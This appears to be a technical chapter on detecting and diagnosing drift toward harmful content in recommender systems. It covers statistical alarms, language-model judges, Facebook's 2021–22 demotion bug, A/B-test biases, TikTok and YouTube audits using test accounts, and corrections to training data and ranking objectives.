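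## Telling drift from noise and finding its cause

Prevalence and the other measurements vary from day to day even when the platform hasn't changed. In Barnett's example, where the true rate is 0.2%, the daily estimate exceeds 0.25% by chance on roughly one day in six. A team has to decide when a rise is too large or too persistent to be noise, and then work out what caused it.

### Choosing a reference and a distance

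Drift tests compare recent data with a reference window, which can be fixed or can move forward with time. If prevalence starts at 0.10% and grows by 2% of its level each week, each week will look much like the one before, but after 26 weeks prevalence will be 0.167%, two thirds higher than in the first week. A comparison with a fixed first-week reference will show that rise. But a fixed reference goes out of date, because by December the differences from January will include Christmas videos and a year of new users. A team can mostly avoid both problems by keeping one reference of each kind.

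To compare whole distributions, teams often use the population stability index (PSI). It sorts records into bins and adds up the changes in each bin's share:

PSI = Σ (c_b − r_b) · ln(c_b / r_b)

Here r_b is the share of reference records in bin b, and c_b is the share of current records. A common alarm threshold for the PSI is 0.2, which is far too high for rare content. If the only bins are "harmful" and "harmless" and the harmful share doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the PSI is 0.0007. The harmful share would have to reach about 5% to set off the alarm.

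Tests that check each column separately can also miss a change in the relationship between columns. For example, suppose teenagers account for half of a platform's views in both January and June, and violent videos account for 2% in both months. If only adults watched the violent videos in January and only teenagers watched them in June, separate tests of the age and topic columns would find no change.

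In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on a table of 137.5 million rows that feeds the recommender of Trendyol, a Turkish shopping platform. They gave each row an artificial outcome and, partway through the table, changed the rule that linked the outcome to the other columns. They then split the table into 50 consecutive blocks and compared each with a fixed reference.

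The best method was a fast version of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the averages of many random functions of all the columns together. When the change altered 5% to 10% of the outcomes, MMD flagged 80.4% of the changed blocks and 3.2% of the unchanged ones, but it flagged none of the changed blocks when the change altered 0.3% to 0.6% of the outcomes. The false-alarm rate may be higher on new data, since Pullu and colleagues set the threshold using some of the unchanged blocks they tested it on.

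They also tried the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test on each column separately. The test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It flagged every block, changed or not, because two columns of identification numbers differed between the reference and the blocks for reasons unrelated to the change, and this hid the real difference.

If harmful views rose from 0.1% to 0.2% of all views, the change would affect an even smaller share of rows than the changes MMD missed at Trendyol. Tests on whole tables can reveal broken inputs or a large shift in behaviour, but a team that wants to catch harmful drift early has to track the share of harmful views directly.

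### False alarms when nothing has changed

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with census data on income. Each day's batch came from the same data as the reference, so every alarm was false. The table shows the average number of days with an alarm.

| Records per day | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI, threshold 0.2 | 30 | 29 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
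| KS test, 5% level | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

With ten bins and 50 records, each bin should hold five records, but by chance one may hold two and another nine. PSI counts these chance differences as change. A platform with millions of views a day could still have this problem when it measures a language with few users, or when it has only a few hundred labelled views.

A detector can also avoid false alarms by being insensitive. In Singh's tests, MMD rarely raised a false alarm, but it missed almost all the shifts that Singh added to people's ages, even a shift of 20 years. The KS test detected the largest shift on up to 90% of days. At Trendyol, MMD did best and the KS test was useless. A team therefore has to try the candidates on its own records rather than rely on published rankings, using quiet periods to count false alarms and artificial changes to count misses.

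Singh also reports that a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter in proportion to the number of tests, greatly reduced false alarms. The detailed results don't support this, because they list identical counts with and without the correction at every batch size.

### Adding up small deviations

The statistician Walter Shewhart devised one of the first alarm rules for factories in the 1920s and 1930s. It raises an alarm when a single observation falls outside set limits, typically three standard deviations from normal. As Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, explain, this can be very slow to catch small changes because it ignores all earlier observations. The cumulative-sum rule (CUSUM), which E. S. Page proposed later, keeps a running total:

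S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h

Here z_t is the day's measurement minus its normal average, in standard deviations. The allowance k is subtracted from the total every day, so the total tends to fall back towards zero when there is only ordinary noise. Teams usually set k to half the rise they want to catch quickly, so k = 0.5 for a rise of one standard deviation.

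In this invented example, h is 5 and true prevalence rises by one standard deviation from day 4 onwards.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.4 | −1.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 6.0 |

The alarm comes on day 13, the tenth day of the rise, although no single day is more than 2.1 standard deviations above normal. In Barnett's example, one standard deviation is about 0.05 percentage points, so a rise of this size would take the true rate from 0.2% to about 0.25%.

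The textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares how many days, on average, each rule takes to raise an alarm after a lasting change.

| Size of change, in standard deviations | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | Three-sigma rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 43.9 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The three-sigma rule detects large jumps faster, such as when a faulty release multiplies harmful views overnight, so it makes sense to run both.

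A CUSUM that watches only for rises will raise a false alarm about every 930 days on average, according to tables from the software company SAS. Increasing h to 6 stretches this to about 2,550 days, and the team then catches a one-standard-deviation rise in 12.4 days instead of 10.4. Halme and Koivunen give the general trade-off. For rare false alarms, the shortest possible average delay is approximately

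delay = ln(γ) / I

where γ is the average time between false alarms and I measures how different the data are after the change. For normally distributed noise and a rise of δ standard deviations, I is δ²/2. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds about 4.6 days to the delay for a one-standard-deviation rise, and about 18 days for a rise half that size.

These figures assume that days are independent, noise is normally distributed and the average is known. Real measurements break all three assumptions. Harmful views may rise every weekend, and the noise in a daily sample with eight harmful views is lopsided. A team should first remove the weekly pattern, then choose h by running the rule on past months in which the team found no drift.

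### Two hundred series at once

A platform that tracks 20 languages, five policy areas and two age groups separately has 200 series. If they are independent and each raises a false alarm every 930 days, the team will get one about every five days. After a few months of false alarms, the team may stop investigating new ones.

The simplest remedy is to raise every threshold. To return to one false alarm in 930 days overall, each series would have to average about 186,000 days between false alarms. By a standard approximation, that requires an h of about 10.3, and the average delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation rise doubles to 21 days.

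A team may accept some false alarms as long as most alarms are real. The expected share of alarms that are false is called the false discovery rate. In *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate*, Gandy and Lau (2012) limit this rate at each point in time across many CUSUM series. They don't reset a series after an alarm, and they cap its running total so that it falls sooner once the series returns to normal.

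Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that limiting the false discovery rate on each fixed day doesn't necessarily limit it on the day a team acts, because the team chooses that day based on the data. If nothing has changed and the team waits for its first alarm, that alarm is false however long it took to arrive, so the false discovery rate at that moment is 100%.

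Dandapanthula and Ramdas instead let the limit on the false discovery rate grow in proportion to the expected length of monitoring. At a level of 0.001 per day, a team that expects to monitor for 100 days before acting has a rate of at most 10%.

One method gives each series a running score that measures the evidence that it has changed. To declare that j of K series have changed, at level α, each of the j scores must reach K / (αj). With 200 series and α = 0.001, a series that rises alone must reach a score of 200,000, but ten that rise together must reach only 20,000 each. For rises of one standard deviation, the lower threshold allows detection about 4.6 days sooner. This suits a recommender because one fault often affects several languages or age groups.

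Detecting a change takes less evidence than identifying which series changed. A team could therefore set alarms on a few pooled series and search the 200 individual series only after one goes off. However, a rise confined to one small language would hardly move a pooled series, so the smallest groups still need their own alarms. When one of these goes off, the team can label a fresh sample from that group before starting a long investigation.

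### A language model as judge

Statistical tests for drift rely on labels, and language models now supply many of them. Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, describe a monitor that the American retailer Target has run for more than six months. Every four hours, it samples products, favouring those with more traffic, and collects the recommendations shown beside them. OpenAI's o3 model scores each recommendation's fit from 1 to 10. A score of 3 or below triggers an alert, and another prompt has the model classify what went wrong.

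On 419 product pairs that people had also labelled, the version in use caught 58% of the bad recommendations, and 53% of its alerts were correct. The alerts still helped engineers find two faults. A calculation error in a collaborative-filtering step produced poor recommendations for slow-selling items in a few categories. These items had so little traffic that overall clicks and sales could easily have hidden the problem. The recommender also filled empty slots with unsuitable products, including an adult horror novel beside a children's board book. On 99 test products, newer algorithms cut the share of recommendations that raised an alert from 41.6% to 9.8%.

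MOSS checks for drift by comparing each run with the past seven days. It warns if the average score drops by 1.5 points or the alert rate rises by 15 percentage points. To catch slow declines, it also compares the past seven days with the past 30, and warns if the score drops by 1 point or the alert rate rises by 10 percentage points. Nesen and colleagues chose these thresholds by judgement and have not yet measured how quickly or reliably they work. A platform couldn't use them for extremist content, because a harmful share of 0.1% could grow a hundredfold without rising by 15 percentage points.

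The company that supplies the judge may also update it without telling anyone. If an update made the judge in the earlier prevalence example mislabel two harmless views in 1,000 instead of one, measured prevalence would rise from 0.19% to 0.29%, even though users were seeing the same content. A CUSUM would raise an alarm, and more labels from the same judge would only seem to confirm the false increase.

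Small changes to a judge can greatly affect its accuracy. When Nesen and colleagues gave GPT-5 the instructions they had tuned for o3, the judge's chance of ranking a bad recommendation below a good one fell from 84% to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

To find out whether the judge has changed, a team can have it rescore a fixed set of items at regular intervals, which Nesen and colleagues recommend alongside their drift checks. The set has to be large when the harm is rare. With 20,000 harmless items, the update in the example would raise the number of wrong flags from about 20 to about 40, but with 500 it would typically add none or one.

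### An order for finding the cause

After an alarm, the team needs comparisons that separate the possible causes. Naveed and colleagues found that detecting problems is largely automated, but people still do much of the investigating. The comparisons below start with labelling, because a labelling error would invalidate the others, then cover changes outside the recommender and finally the recommender itself.

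| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling change | Label an old sample again with today's reviewers or judge | The old sample's harmful share rises too |
| News event | Compare subjects linked to the news with other subjects, in searches as well as in the feed | Searches rise at the same time, and other subjects stay flat |
| Content supply | Compare the harmful share of views with the harmful share of uploads | Both rise by about the same factor |
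| User mix | Recalculate prevalence with last month's proportions of each user group | Most of the rise disappears |
| Model release | Run the same stored requests through the old and new models | The new model places harmful items higher |
| Broken demotion | Compare the penalty each marked item should receive with the one in its final score | Some marked items have no penalty |

A change in the mix of users can raise the prevalence of harmful content even when nobody's feed has changed. For example, harmful content might make up 0.4% of new accounts' views and 0.1% of older accounts' views. If new accounts then grow from 10% to 30% of all views, overall prevalence rises from 0.13% to 0.19%. Recalculating with the old proportions brings it back to 0.13%. The team may still want to fix what new users see, but recent code changes won't explain the rise.

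Causes can also overlap. If creators upload more hostile videos because the recommender has rewarded them, the content-supply comparison will show that uploads rose, but not why.

Replaying stored requests tests only how the models differ on identical inputs. To measure how a release changes what people watch next, the team needs a randomised comparison. The team doesn't have to follow the order rigidly. If harmful views jump an hour after a release, the release is the obvious place to start, and the team may need to limit the harm before it knows the cause.

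### Facebook's ranking failure of 2021–22

In October 2021, Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed, according to an internal report described in The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months* (2022). The feed was distributing posts it should have demoted, from accounts that Facebook's fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading misinformation. Views of those posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide.

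The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks and then kept returning until they fixed the problem on 11 March 2022. They found that the system had also failed to demote posts that probably contained nudity or violence, and posts from Russian state media, which Facebook had promised to stop recommending after the invasion of Ukraine. According to the internal report, this "massive ranking failure" had exposed up to half of News Feed views to potential "integrity risks".

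Meta confirmed the incident but disputed its importance. Its spokesman, Joe Osborne, said the company had "detected inconsistencies in downranking on five separate occasions", which coincided with small, temporary increases in its internal metrics. He said the company had traced them to a software bug that did not affect the removal of posts that broke the rules. In Arab News' *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022), Osborne added that the story had "vastly overstated" the bug. He said it had affected very few views because most posts are never eligible for demotion, and that other protections had kept working. Carpenter (2022) noted in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* that Osborne gave no data to support this, and that the leaked report did not establish how many posts and extra views were involved.

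The two reports could both be true. If the misinformation accounts normally received 1% of all views, a 30% rise would take them to about 1.3%, a large change for those accounts but a small one in the whole feed. The "half of all views" may refer to views that passed through the faulty system, perhaps few of which were of harmful posts. Outsiders can't check either explanation without Meta's figures.

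The Verge doesn't say why the search took five months, but we can guess some of the reasons. According to the internal documents, the bug dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021, so engineers who compared the October ranker with September's might have found nothing wrong. The fault also came and went, so they may have had only short periods to study it. And a sudden surge of misinformation could easily have been a reaction to the news.

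The engineers had already noticed the surge, so a better drift alarm would probably not have helped much, but a direct check on demotion might have. Suppose Facebook marked 100,000 posts a day for a penalty that halves their score, and 4,000 of them reached the feed with their full score. Counting those 4,000 would reveal the fault that day and show which stage to investigate, without labelling or a statistical test. If a few posts were already escaping demotion before October 2021, the count might have exposed the bug then. The check takes little computing, so a platform can run it all the time instead of waiting until it has ruled out every other cause.

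The check has to use the final score that determined each post's place in the feed. If the penalty went missing between two parts of Facebook's system, a check on the first part would have found nothing wrong.

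## Controlled experiments and test accounts

A drift alarm goes off only after users have begun to see more harmful content. Before a new ranker reaches everyone, a team can learn some of what it will do by running it on old logs, testing it on simulated users and releasing it to a small random group.

### Before full release

Replaying stored requests through the new ranker, as described earlier, requires the fewest resources. If a harmful item would reach the top ten in 1.4% of requests, compared with 1.0% under the current ranker, the team can stop the release before it affects users. But a replay can't show how users would react to videos that only the new ranker would recommend, or what the ranker would show them next.

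Simulated users can react to anything, for as many rounds as the team likes. As Lucherini and colleagues point out, a test at a single point in time reveals little about effects that build up through repeated use. The results depend on how the simulated users behave, so it helps to vary their behavior. If the share of harmful content rises whether users are choosy or watch anything, the new ranker probably has a problem. If it rises only for users who watch anything, the team needs to find out how many real users do that.

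Next, the team can give the new ranker to a random 1% of users and compare them with another random 1% who keep the old one. News events and surges of uploads affect both groups alike, so they can't explain a difference between the groups. Companies usually raise the share of users with the new ranker in steps, which engineers call a ramp-up. Since the test may harm the people in it, the team should decide in advance what result will end it, such as a harmful share 20% above the other group's.

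Enforcing a limit like that takes a lot of data. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, the number of labelled views in each group is

n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the harmful shares under the old and new rankers. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 labels per group, and a rise from 0.1% to 0.12% takes about 431,000. In the first days, a team can therefore catch only large increases, unless it also uses classifier scores for millions of views.

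A holdout, like the one Twitter kept from 2016, runs for much longer. The platform leaves a small random group on an older or simpler system for a year or more, which can reveal the combined effect of dozens of releases whose individual effects were too small to detect. It should keep adding new accounts to the holdout, because people who have already used the main feed still follow accounts they followed there. Creators also adapt to the main ranker, and people in the holdout see their posts too, so the comparison misses part of the effect. An old model may also handle new slang and subjects badly, which would make the new one look better than it is.

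### Why a two-week test can miss a feedback loop

In the earlier threshold model, each monthly retraining multiplied the odds of showing a harmful clip by 1.1. Suppose a new ranker behaves the same way, while the harmful share under the old ranker stays at 0.1%.

| Length of test | Harmful share, old ranker | Harmful share, new ranker | Labels needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.10% | 0.10% | No difference to detect |
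| One month | 0.10% | 0.11% | 1,650,000 |
| Six months | 0.10% | 0.18% | 36,000 |
| Twelve months | 0.10% | 0.31% | 7,000 |

After two weeks, the model hasn't been retrained for the first time. Even with daily retraining, the difference would be hard to detect by then, because each round changes the model only slightly. After a year the difference is easy to detect, but by then the people with the new ranker are seeing three times as much harmful content.

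These figures assume that each ranker learns only from its own group. In many tests, engineers train both rankers on a single log of both groups' reactions. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias. Suppose the harmful share would be 0.1% if everyone had the old ranker and 0.2% if everyone had the new one, entirely because of what each would learn from its own log. If both learn from the same mixed log, both might settle at about 0.15%, and the test would find no difference. If only 1% of users have the new ranker, 99% of its training data comes from people who saw the old ranker's choices, so the new ranker's feedback loop hardly starts, however long the test runs.

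In a test on a recommender with millions of users, Brennan and colleagues found signs that the old version was learning from data generated by the new one. The company gave some countries a new version that boosted recently published content and kept the old version in others. Among the countries that kept the old version, those whose earlier viewing overlapped more with that of the treated countries watched more of this content during the test. This is a correlation between countries, so it isn't conclusive.

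*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves that, for some simple learning algorithms, a shared log can make the worse ranker look better. For example, a "greedy" ranker always shows the clip with the highest engagement rate so far. If it tries a hateful clip and a cooking clip once each, and by chance only the hateful clip gets a like, it will show the hateful clip every time from then on, even if people are more likely to engage with the cooking clip. When it is tested against a ranker that sometimes shows clips at random, it learns from the shared log that the cooking clip does better, without having to show any random clips itself. It wins the test, but after full release it would no longer have the other ranker's data to correct its mistakes.

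Li and colleagues propose a check that uses the ramp-up. If a ranker looks better in the comparison, but the combined results for both groups get worse as more users receive it, the comparison is probably wrong about which ranker is better. They developed the check for measures such as engagement. A team could also try it on harmful views, by watching whether the harmful share of views across both groups rises as more users receive an apparently safer ranker.

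Brennan and colleagues also simulated three ways to reduce the bias. In the first, each ranker trains only on its own group's data. In the second, whole clusters of similar users, such as everyone in one country, get the same ranker. In the third, the platform splits the videos as well as the users, so that the two groups share neither. All three reduced the bias, but separate training data left each ranker with less to learn from, and splitting the videos also left it with fewer to recommend, which distorted the results in new ways. Clustering avoided this but removed the least bias in the main comparison and gave less precise estimates.

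Lack of data is a particular problem for extremist clips. A clip that 10,000 people would watch across the platform might get 100 viewers in a 1% group, so a ranker trained only on that group would have little data on it. For a risky release, the best option is probably to create two equal groups, each large enough to train its own ranker, and keep them separate through several retrainings.

### How test accounts work

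Outsiders can't run these experiments without the platform's help, so they mostly use test accounts. They first seed an interest, usually by searching for a subject and watching videos about it. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) then checked about 60 recommendations for each of its 25 accounts to see whether TikTok had picked up the intended political leaning.

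*Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) reports that keyword searches temporarily raised exposure to harmful content to between 1.5 and 7.5 times the level during passive scrolling. An audit that measured the feed straight after seeding an account with searches would therefore overstate its later exposure.

After seeding, the account follows fixed rules so that changes in its behaviour don't cause changes in the feed. The rules used to be simple, such as watching any video with a certain hashtag. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues had a language model choose the actions of 1,120 accounts on X in November 2024. They wrote 14 personas and gave each to 80 accounts. Within a persona, some accounts differed from the rest only in the age, gender or location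 that X could see or infer. Averaged over all personas, these differences had little effect on the feed, but for some personas they changed it noticeably, in varying directions.

Researchers also need a matched account for comparison. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026), a study of advertising to minors on TikTok, paired each simulated minor with a simulated adult of the same gender, location and interests. An audit of extremist content would pair a seeded account with a neutral one. Two accounts that behave identically still get different videos, so researchers need several identical accounts to measure this noise.

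Finally, someone has to label what appears. Large audits now leave this to language models, with the errors described earlier.

### The 2026 audit of drift on TikTok

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, by Branislav Pecher and colleagues, followed 68 accounts that posed as Americans aged 18 to 24. The researchers assigned most accounts one side of one polarising topic, such as opposition to vaccines. The polarising topics were the flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change and US politics, and cooking was the neutral topic.

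Each account searched for its topic and watched 25 matching videos in full, liking and bookmarking each one. After a day's pause, it scrolled through the "For You" feed for up to an hour a day. It watched, liked and bookmarked videos that matched its topic and side, and skipped most others after a second or two. All but four of the accounts also watched, liked and bookmarked any cooking videos. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to classify the videos from their descriptions and audio transcripts. On 350 hand-labelled videos, it identified the topic correctly at least 95% of the time and the side at least 90%.

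Pecher and colleagues measured three kinds of drift:

- Preference-aligned drift is a change in the share of videos that match any of the account's interests, including cooking.
- Polarisation-topic drift is a change in the balance between the polarising topic and cooking.
- Polarisation-stance drift is a change in the balance between the two sides of the polarising topic.

Researchers seeded 32 accounts with both cooking and a polarising topic. Videos on either topic soon made up about 70% of these accounts' feeds, but nearly all of them were about cooking. Adding another 25 polarising videos after the third day made almost no difference.

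Another 32 accounts started with only a polarising topic, though they still watched any cooking videos that appeared. The table shows what the eight accounts for each topic received over 15 days.

| Topic | Videos on the topic | Balance with cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | Cooking took over |
| Vaccination | 126 | Cooking took over, passing half of the feed near the end |
| Flat earth | 735 | The topic grew at first, but cooking led after five days |
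| US politics | 5,117 | Politics stayed ahead, with cooking at about 25% of the feed |

Accounts seeded with one side of an issue showed no drift in stance. In US politics, they mostly kept receiving content from that side. The evidence is weaker for the other topics because accounts that opposed vaccines, for example, saw an average of only two videos on the subject.

The last four accounts watched videos from both sides of US politics for nine days in January 2026. They received far more videos opposing right-wing politics than supporting it, and the imbalance grew slightly, from about −0.7 to −0.8 on a scale where −1 means only opposing videos. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States at the time may explain this.

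The accounts' own rules may have contributed to the disappearance of climate and vaccine videos. Once polarising videos became scarce, cooking videos were almost the only ones an account could like, and each like was a signal to recommend more of them. Accounts that ignored cooking videos might have received more vaccine videos, but the only accounts that ignored them were the four that watched both sides of US politics. Pecher and colleagues argue that popularity alone can't explain the result, because hashtags about vaccines are about as common as those about US politics. TikTok may also limit some of this content deliberately, as it does with certain searches about climate change. An outside audit can't distinguish such limits from the effects of the ranking algorithm.

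Cooking is also unusually popular, so another neutral topic might have displaced less. All the accounts were new, and TikTok may try out a wider range of videos on new users. The audit covered one country, and its accounts always combined watching, liking and bookmarking, which few people do. It also measured polarising topics in general, so a video encouraging vaccination counted as much as one spreading a conspiracy theory.

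### Why audits are hard to repeat

In early 2025, several of the same researchers had tried to repeat earlier TikTok audits. The work took about nine person-months (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*). The published code for one audit was incomplete, and the code for another was no longer available. TikTok changed its web pages several times during the work. It banned five accounts before the study ended and 15 more afterwards, and it banned accounts in Italy so quickly that the researchers couldn't run the audit there. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) warns that TikTok's frequent updates may break its code as well.

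The earlier audits had found that following a creator influenced the feed most, whereas Mosnar and colleagues found that watching a video for longer did. They couldn't establish how much of the discrepancy came from changes at TikTok and how much from differences in method.

The result depended heavily on the length of the audit. When accounts liked videos on chosen subjects, the share of those videos in their feeds fell until they had seen about 1,000 videos, then rose above the share for accounts that had only watched such videos for longer. A researcher who stopped at 500 videos would have concluded that liking videos doesn't increase the share of similar ones.

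Even this finding is uncertain. When Mosnar and colleagues requested their accounts' data from TikTok, most of the likes and follows were missing, apparently because the accounts had used the website instead of the app. Pecher and colleagues also used the website, so their accounts may have influenced the feed mainly by watching videos. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) tests the mobile app.

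*How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, 2024) found that the most recent video influenced recommendations more than the 32 videos used to train the account. The recommendations beside the first video averaged 13.7 million views. Ten clicks later, the average was 6.0 million and the videos came from a narrower range of channels. A short audit would therefore suggest that YouTube favours popular videos, while a longer one could suggest that it leads people towards obscure ones. Watching 10% of each training video had the same effect as watching all of it, but this may not be true on TikTok.

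### A proposal for a daily alarm

The following design is an untested proposal. A platform team could avoid several of these problems because it can exempt its test accounts from bans, confirm that their actions register, and keep their reactions out of the training data.

Every day, the team would start 20 identical accounts for each of several extremist interests, and 20 for each of several neutral ones. Each account would watch 25 seed videos, wait a day, then scroll through 300 recommendations under fixed rules. The team would compare each day's accounts with earlier accounts at the same age, since older accounts have had longer to drift. A second set of accounts would run for a month to catch slower changes.

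Suppose an average of 5% of the videos shown to test accounts that share an interest are extremist, with a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points between accounts. The average of 20 accounts would have a standard deviation of about 1 point. If the true share rose to 6%, the CUSUM rule described earlier would take about ten days to raise an alarm with 20 accounts, or about four days with 80. About 300 of the 6,000 videos shown to the 20 accounts each day would be extremist, about three times the number of harmful items in the random sample of 96,000 views described earlier.

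The team should vary the test accounts' viewing rules as well as their interests. Some accounts could watch every extremist video, some could watch only a few, and others could stop watching them after a week, to measure how quickly the feed stops recommending them. When an alarm goes off, running the same accounts on the previous ranker would show whether the latest release caused it.

Test accounts can't reveal how real people would behave. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) points out that even well-trained test accounts depend on the auditor's assumptions about users. Real people get bored, argue with friends, and arrive from other websites with existing interests. The counterfactual bots on YouTube began with real viewing histories, which made their starting point more realistic, but the researchers still had to decide what each account did next.

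Test accounts also can't show how many people a change affects. If the extremist share of their feeds doubles on a platform with 100 million users, the change could affect a million people or a thousand, depending on how many share the seeded interest. To find out, the team has to use its own logs to measure what its most exposed users are seeing.

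## Corrections to the training data and the objective

If a team traces harmful drift to the recommender, it can correct the logged data used to train the ranker or the objective the ranker optimizes. Each correction has drawbacks, and most can fail in ways that a short test won't reveal.

### Random showings and propensity weights

A ranker can't learn how ordinary viewers react to clips it never shows them. The most direct remedy is to fill a small share of feed slots at random and record which ones.

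Suppose the invented platform shows each of its 100,000 users 100 clips a day from a pool of 10,000, of which 100 are extremist. If it fills 1% of places at random, it makes 100,000 random showings a day, about 1,000 of them of extremist clips. If the true average engagement rate for extremist clips is 2.4%, one day's estimate would be accurate to within about 1 percentage point, which is enough to rule out the 14.8% in the raw log.

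The drawback is that the platform deliberately shows extremist clips 1,000 times a day, mostly to people who don't want them. Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* that uniformly random recommendations also make a service worse to use. The team could leave out clips that a safety classifier flags, but it would then learn nothing new about how people react to them.

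Random showings also make inverse-propensity weights more usable, because they give every eligible clip a nonzero chance of appearing. That chance can still be tiny, which makes the estimate for a single clip unstable, so pooling all clips of one kind is better. The team should also record each probability when the clip is shown, since reconstructing it later adds error.

Few researchers have tested such weights on live users. In a 2025 review of corrections tested over repeated retraining or in live experiments, Stoecker and colleagues found five that used reweighting. Researchers had tested three of them only in simulations and the other two, for news and for videos, in live experiments.

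### Very active users and fake accounts

Capping each person's influence is simpler than weighting. In the earlier example, each of the thousand enthusiasts saw 50 extremist clips. If the platform kept records of only five of those clips per enthusiast, chosen at random, the logged engagement rate would fall from 14.8% to 3.8%.

The cap does little to change what the enthusiasts themselves are recommended, because five records may be enough to reveal their taste. It also discards data about people whose heavy use is harmless. Someone with ten accounts can contribute 50 records instead of five, so the platform also has to find linked and fake accounts.

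*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Some platforms cap the influence of blocks and reports because people use them strategically to try to suppress posts. Platforms have also explored trust scores for users, which can help identify coordinated groups and decide whether to reduce a reported post's reach immediately or wait for a reviewer.

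How quickly a platform finds fake accounts also matters. If it takes ten days to find a network of them and retrains its ranker daily, it will have trained ten versions on the network's likes. But a hasty purge can remove real users, since volunteers who all support one candidate can look much like a network of fakes.

### Why deleting a video doesn't undo its influence

A platform often removes a video only after thousands of people have watched it. The platform then has to decide whether to keep their reactions in the training data.

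Deleting a video does little to undo its effect on later recommendations. Suppose a man's vector is (0.2, 0.1), and he watches ten clips that glorify an attack, each with a vector close to (0, 1). Training on the records of these views moves his vector to (0.2, 0.8). A similar new clip, with vector (0.1, 0.9), now scores 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74 for him, compared with 0.11 before. If moderators then delete the ten old clips, his vector doesn't change, and the new clip still scores 0.74.

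The effect also reaches other people, because the same network computes everyone's vectors. De Pasquale and colleagues note that learned vectors encode whatever imbalances the training data contain. To remove the direct effect, engineers have to delete the reactions from the log and from each user's history, then retrain from scratch, because some of the effect can persist if they continue training from the current weights. Retraining from scratch still leaves an indirect effect, since the log contains other clips the man watched because the old ranker recommended them.

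Deleting every reaction removes reports and quick exits along with the likes, so the next ranker has fewer examples of people rejecting such material. A team could instead drop the likes and keep the reports, which would lower the predictions for similar clips. But if moderators had removed a history lesson by mistake, this would lower the predictions for other history lessons too, so the team would need to restore the records after a successful appeal.

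### Changing what the ranker rewards

Even with perfect data, the weight on comments could lead a ranker to put the post about driving out refugees above the photo of the church roof in Clara's feed. In 2021 Facebook stopped counting predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts, according to a company statement that Cunningham and colleagues quote. With that change, the photo would rank above the post in Clara's feed, with a score of at least 0.10 against 0.03.

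This correction depends on recognising political posts, so a hateful joke that a classifier labels as humour keeps its credit. The correction may also cause the platform to lose users. Workshop participants thought that reactions requiring effort, such as long comments, generally predicted continued use of a service better than quick ones such as likes.

Platforms have also added signals other than engagement, such as a quality score that rates a post regardless of who is viewing it. Tests of such signals are among the experiments that Cunningham and colleagues collected, mostly from leaked Facebook documents.

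| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether people would call them "worth your time" | Views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test |
| Facebook predicted who would dislike a post, using clicks on the "X" that hides it | Viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%, and "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% |
| YouTube lowered the scores of tabloid-style videos | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but had recovered and was rising relative to a holdout after three months |
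| Facebook removed some quality scores from the ranking for a random group | The group saw about 0.4% more posts after a month, but was less active than other users after two years |

The last two results suggest that a company relying on a two-week test could reject a correction whose later benefits would make up for its early losses. None of the four measured extremist content specifically.

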